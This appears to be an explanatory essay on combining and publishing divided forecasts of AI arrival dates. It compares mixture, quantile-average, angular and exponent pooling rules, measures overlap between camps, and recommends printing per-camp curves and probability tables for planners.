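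Recent events have mostly surprised people who expected slow progress. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a math problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a problem of this kind in September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

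However, some of this evidence can't separate the camps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But others expect AI late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it, and they may have predicted the same scores as the short camp. If so, the scores shouldn't change their weight. Evidence on whether AI research keeps accelerating when computing power doesn't is more useful, because that is the mechanism in dispute. METR's report bears on this, but Tadepalli's doubts about how much of the acceleration AI caused make it uncertain how much weight the report deserves.

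It may take a while to tell whether a predicted milestone has arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but warned that some kinds of automation could take time to judge, especially if companies keep their most powerful systems to themselves. It was also unclear whether Anthropic thought its prediction was more likely than not, and without a probability, nobody can work out how much a miss should reduce a forecaster's weight.

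### Plans that can branch

The hazard rate matters most for preparations that cost money every year. Suppose having an emergency team on standby when AI arrives is worth 20 times the team's annual cost to an organisation. The team is worth paying for whenever the hazard rate is above 5% per year. Under the invented mixture, the organisation should keep the team from 2027 to mid-2032, then disband it and rebuild it by early 2039. Under the quantile average, it should start the team around the start of 2032 and never disband it.

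Disbanding the team saves less than it seems to, because the risk in the quiet years is low but not zero. Under the mixture, disbanding is worthwhile only if rebuilding costs less than about three years of running the team. With the wide lognormal curves, the hazard rate is still about 5% in 2045, so the organisation shouldn't disband the team before then.

Branching helps more when the planner can put off a choice. Suppose a plan works only if AI arrives within two years of its target year. Under the mixture, a plan aimed at 2029 has a 35% chance of success. If the planner can also start preparing for 2045 once 2033 has passed without AI, the chance that one of the two attempts succeeds rises to 48%. There is a 50% chance that AI arrives by 2033 and the second attempt isn't needed.

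The start of 2033 is a good date for that decision because the camps' predictions have diverged by then. Two years earlier, the short camp still has 14% of the weight and the chance of arrival within two years is 13%, which is too high to abandon the early plan. Mowshowitz wants real plans to have this kind of flexibility, and thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow or has no fallback for a longer wait. He adds that many of the people who, in November 2026, moved their forecasts to earlier dates should have done so months before. Planners who decide in advance which observations will make them switch plans are less likely to delay in this way.

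The trigger should count only the years when companies were developing AI as fast as they could. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments paused development in 2027, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher at the end of that year would not be evidence against their forecast. If a slowdown delayed both invented camps' dates by two years, reaching 2033 without AI would raise the long camp's weight to 86% instead of 98%, and the early plan would still be worth keeping.

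## How should a split forecast be published?

Many readers will see only one date from a pooled forecast, usually its median. When the camps are far apart, that date can fall in the gap between them. The invented mixture has a median of 2033 but gives only a 1.4% chance of arrival during that year. A small change in the camp weights also moves the median a long way.

| Illustration: short camp's weight | Median, mixture | Median, quantile average | Arrival before 2031, mixture | Arrival before 2031, quantile average |
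|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2030.9 | 2035.4 | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 2033 | 2037 | 43% | 7% |
| 40% | 2039.2 | 2038.6 | 34% | 4% |

A median moves quickly when little probability lies near it. If the short camp's weight rises by a small amount Δw, the mixture's median m becomes earlier by about

Δw × (F₁(m) − F₂(m)) / f(m)

years, where f is the mixture's density. With the median at 2035, the camps' cumulative probabilities differ by 95 percentage points and the density is about 1% per year, so one percentage point of weight moves the median by about a year. The same change moves the quantile average's median by two months.

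If publishers weight panellists equally, each camp's weight depends on how many of its members are on the panel. If a survey draws 20 people at random from a field split evenly between the invented camps, there is about a 50% chance that at least 12 will come from the same camp. That would put the mixture's median at 2031 or earlier, or at 2039 or later. Two surveys of the same field could therefore produce medians eight years apart even if nobody had changed their mind.

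The quantile average's median is steadier, but it falls on dates that neither camp expects. The probability of arrival by a fixed date is a better number to publish. Under the mixture, it changes in proportion to the change in weights, here by about 8 percentage points for every 10 points of weight shifted between the camps, so a small shift can't make it jump.

### Naming a year

A scenario has to happen in some year, and readers tend to treat that year as a prediction. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In an online discussion of Ord's essay, one of the scenario's authors said they kept 2027 because it had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. They also wanted the scenario to represent one person's view, to avoid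 design by committee. The author saw nothing wrong with choosing the most likely year, as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers were open about it.

A critic in the same discussion would have preferred a later year, because the public may dismiss the whole project once 2027 has passed. A defender compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone whose steps add up to four months might promise the work in six, to allow for delays they can't predict individually, but the four-month plan is easier for others to follow and criticise. The author conceded that pushing for a date between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's would probably have been reasonable.

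When two camps' medians are three years apart, a date between them does little harm. For the invented camps, the date in between would be 2037, which is in the trough. The percentile test wouldn't rule it out, because the mixture's 15th and 85th percentiles are about 2028 and 2048, and every year in the trough lies between them. Anyone writing scenarios for two separated camps needs two, one near each peak, and should print each camp's weight beside its scenario.

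Ord warns that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If the year passes without it, they may dismiss the forecasters and everyone associated with them. He expected some of this in 2027, since many media outlets had reported the scenario as a precise prediction. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in that year, so the title may prove more accurate than he feared, though that would be partly luck, given the two men's medians at the time.

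Another reader of Ord's essay suggested printing the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, as American universities do with the test scores of students they accept. This is better than printing one number, but it can still hide a trough. The invented mixture's quartiles are 2029, 2033 and 2045, or 2, 6 and 18 years after the start of 2027. A single lognormal curve with a median wait of 6 years and a log-spread of 1.63 has the same quartiles but only one peak, in mid-2027. The lognormal curve gives a 12% chance of arrival from 2033 to 2037, while the mixture gives under 5%.

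### Rules between the two pools

A publisher who dislikes both pools can choose one in between. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* extends vertical and horizontal averaging to other angles. On a chart of cumulative probability, a line sloping down to the right crosses each camp's curve, and the midpoint of the crossings is a point on the pooled curve. Parallel lines give the other points. Horizontal lines (0°) give the quantile average and vertical lines (90°) give the mixture. The pool's mean is the same at every angle.

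Taylor and Meng illustrate this with two normal curves whose means are three standard deviations apart. Two peaks appear only at angles above about 85°. For the invented camps, the second peak appears at about 68° if the date axis runs from the short camp's 1% quantile to the long camp's 99% quantile. If the axis ran from 2024 to 2100, the second peak would appear at about 79°, so readers can't interpret a published angle unless the publisher also states the scale of the chart.

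Taylor and Meng choose the angle by scoring past forecasts. They tested this on weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States and in each state. For most groups of states, the best angle was 80–85° for the whole distribution but only 15–40° for the 95% range, so even with plenty of data, the right setting depends on which part of the forecast matters. Nobody has such data for the arrival of AI. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests a steeper angle when forecasters are more overconfident, at least if their forecasts have the same symmetric shape and spread. A publisher who thinks AI forecasters are overconfident could use this to justify staying close to the mixture.

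Another family of rules averages densities at the same date, but with an adjustable exponent r:

f(x) is proportional to (½f₁(x)ʳ + ½f₂(x)ʳ)^(1/r).

With r = 1, this pool is the mixture. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean of the densities, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) plot such pools for two normal curves and find that small values of r concentrate the probability in one region, while large values keep both peaks.

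The exponent at which this changes has a simple formula when the camps have the same standard deviation s. Raising a normal density to the power r gives another bell-shaped curve, with standard deviation s/√r. The outer power 1/r changes the heights of the peaks but not their number. By the usual condition for two peaks, the distance d between the means must then be more than 2s/√r, so r must be greater than 4s²/d². For the invented camps, whose spreads differ, the threshold for r is about 0.18.

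At r = ½ the pool has a simple form, since squaring the average of the square roots gives

¼f₁ + ¼f₂ + ½√(f₁f₂).

After rescaling, this is a mixture with 43% of the weight on each camp and 14% on a compromise curve centred on 2030.6. The exponent therefore determines the weight on the compromise curve.

Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that for any exponent r from 0 to 1, the pool's log score (the logarithm of the density it gave to what happened) is at least as good as the contributors' average score, whatever the outcome. The guarantee fails outside that range. It holds for exponents on both sides of 0.18, so a publisher can't use it to decide whether to keep the second peak. In their tests on image and text classifiers, the best exponent was about 0.3–0.5 for pictures of skin lesions, 0.6–1 for film reviews and 1.4 for a general set of images. As with the angle, choosing the exponent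 would require past results.

| Illustration: rule, with equal weights | Peaks | Arrival before 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile average (0°) | 2037 | 7% |
| Angular average at 45° | near 2036 | 14% |
| Angular average at 80° | near 2031 and 2043 | 29% |
| Mixture (90°, or exponent 1) | near 2029 and 2045 | 43% |
| Exponent ½ | near 2029 and 2045 | 44% |
| Exponent 0 | 2030.6 | 56% |

A median pool instead takes the middle one of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date. Taylor and Meng prove that with an odd number of forecasters, taking the median vertically, horizontally or at any angle gives the same curve. Suppose six of eleven forecasters hold the short camp's view and five hold the long camp's. The middle probability is then always the short camp's, so the pool is that camp's curve, with a median of 2029. If one of the six switches camps, the pool becomes the long camp's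 curve and the median moves to 2045.

Trimming drops some forecasters' probabilities at each date and averages the rest. Suppose a panel has 12 people in the short camp and 8 in the long camp. Removing the four highest and four lowest probabilities leaves eight from the short camp and four from the long one, which raises the short camp's weight from 60% to 67%. Removing eight from each end leaves only the short camp. If the publisher instead removes the middle eight, six people remain from each camp, so the two camps get equal weight.

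Medians and outer trimming make sense when a few extreme answers are probably mistakes. But when 8 out of 20 people share a view for similar reasons, dropping their view in effect means assuming that the majority is right.

### The case for not pooling

Some specialists in expert judgement would publish only the camps' separate curves. Keith (1996) raised the question in climate research with *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* The engineer and policy researcher M. Granger Morgan, in his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, thinks it is generally better to display the range of judgements than to combine them. If the experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined curve may not represent anyone's judgement. This objection to the compromise peak applies to the mixture too, since nobody in either invented camp expects arrival around either 2029 or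 2045, with a lower chance in between.

Morgan also points out that people who choose experts for such a study usually want to include every major school of thought, not to draw a representative sample. If a panel includes three members of a small school to make sure its view is heard, counting how many experts hold each view gives that school a weight that nobody intended.

Morgan's firmest advice is never to combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, one whose output isn't proportional to its inputs. Suppose an organisation will monitor AI companies until AI arrives. The short camp expects this to take 2 years and cost 10 million a year, and the long camp expects 18 years at 1 million a year. Their expected totals are 20 million and 18 million, an average of 19 million. A modeller who averages the years and the yearly costs before multiplying them gets 10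 years at 5.5 million a year, or 55 million, about three times what either camp expects.

The advice is too strict when a mixture of the camps' date forecasts is a model's only disputed input, because expected values under a mixture are weighted averages of the camps' expected values. Problems come from averaging quantiles, and from pooling several inputs separately when each camp's answers belong together.

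The main reply is that whoever has to act needs a single answer. Winkler's 1968 paper *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* starts from a decision-maker who has consulted several experts and must combine their views. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* gives a practical reason from health economics, where a forecast is often one input to a larger model with other uncertain parts. Running the model separately for every expert can produce more scenarios than a decision-maker can use. For example, two views on each of five inputs would produce 32 scenarios.

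Bolger and Rowe have made a version of this reply, writing that policymaking commonly needs a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Morgan (2015) disagrees in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, arguing that policymakers commonly want one because it makes their lives easier, and that they shouldn't hide behind a calculation that masks important disagreements.

Both sides have a point, because a publisher and a decision-maker have different jobs. Decision-makers can't avoid weights, since their choices imply some even if they never write them down. Suppose plan A beats plan B by an amount g₁ if the short camp is right, and B beats A by g₂ if the long camp is right. Choosing A makes sense only if the short camp's weight is above

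g₂ / (g₁ + g₂).

When a plan works only within two years of its target, the best target switches from 2045 to 2029 once the planner's weight on the short camp reaches about 27%. Many planners could say whether their weight is above or below 27% even if they couldn't give an exact figure.

If a publisher prints both camps' curves, readers can calculate the mixture for any weight they choose. Nobody can reliably recover those curves from a pooled forecast alone. If the publisher adds a pool, it should say which rule it used and why. The evidence for such choices is often limited. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which set out to recommend standard methods, found a lack of empirical support for almost every option it considered.

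### Measuring the overlap first

How much a pool hides depends on how far the camps' curves overlap, and a publisher can measure this before pooling. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for planning clinical trials, uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

∫ √(f₁(x)f₂(x)) dx,

which is 1 for identical curves and 0 for curves with no overlap. A value near 1 supports pooling. With a low value, Penn warns, pooling may obscure a real disagreement that the analyst should report separately. For two normal curves the coefficient is

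√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

For the invented camps, the first factor is 0.77 and the second is 0.20, so the overlap is about 0.16. The two doctors in Penn's example expect response rates of 30% and 42% for a cancer drug, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 percentage points. The same formula gives an overlap of about 0.79, and Penn pools their forecasts.

Penn doesn't give a threshold for pooling, but the mathematics suggests one for two normal curves with equal spreads and equal weights. Their overlap is exp(−d²/(8s²)), where d is the distance between the means and s is the standard deviation of each curve. The mixture has two peaks only when the overlap is below 0.61, its value when the means are 2s apart. A smaller overlap also makes the quantile average's compromise peak more artificial, because the average's density at the midpoint is either camp's density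 there divided by the overlap.

Changing the time axis can add or remove a peak but doesn't change the overlap, so overlap is the safer figure to report. It also allows a rough comparison with real forecasters. In 2023, Erdil's median wait was ten times Kokotajlo's. If both forecasts were lognormal with a log-spread of 1.1 to 1.4, as one of Kokotajlo's later forecasts suggests, their overlap was about 0.58–0.71. That would put two of the best-known opponents in this debate much closer to Penn's doctors than to the invented camps.

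Overlap can be low even when forecasters aren't split into two camps. Two forecasters who both expect AI in 2035, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 years, have an overlap of only 0.44, though they disagree only about how sure to be. For normal curves, publishing the two factors separately would show this, because the second factor would be exactly 1.

### What to print

The publisher should first state the milestone's exact definition, when people gave their forecasts, and whether those forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The publisher should then explain how it sorted people into camps. It is better to sort them by a disagreement that explains their predicted dates, such as whether AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Sorting by the predicted dates alone would create camps even if the forecasts were evenly spread. If no such disagreement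 divides the panel, the publisher can plot every forecaster's curve as a thin line behind the pooled curve, as Grace and colleagues did with their survey of AI researchers.

The main chart should show the cumulative curves for each camp and for the mixture on the same axes. A density chart can go beside it, but its bins and time scale can hide a real trough or create a false one. The publisher should state the camp weights in the text and explain where they came from, because counting panellists is very different from judging which camp is right. If the publisher thinks both camps may be wrong, the weight left for that possibility needs its own curve.

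The most useful part for planners is a table of probabilities for periods that matter to their decisions. For the invented camps, these periods might roughly match US presidential terms until 2037.

| Illustration: arrival | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture, equal weights | Mixture, short camp's weight from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 20–30% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 48% | 2% | 25% | 20–29% |
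| 2033 to 2037 | 2% | 7% | 5% | 4–5% |
| 2037 to 2045 | under 0.1% | 41% | 20% | 16–25% |
| After 2045 | under 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 20–30% |

Planners can use the last column to see which figures they can rely on without agreeing on how much weight each camp should get. Across the whole range of weights, the chance of arrival from 2033 to 2037 stays at 4–5%, while the mixture's median moves from 2031 to 2039.

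Many people will read only a headline or one sentence. When a reader asked Ord how to explain a broad forecast to friends who don't think in distributions, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. A similar sentence for the invented camps would be "Forecasters are split between dates around 2029 and around 2045, and the chance of AI arriving before 2033 is 40% to 60%, depending on how much you trust each side."
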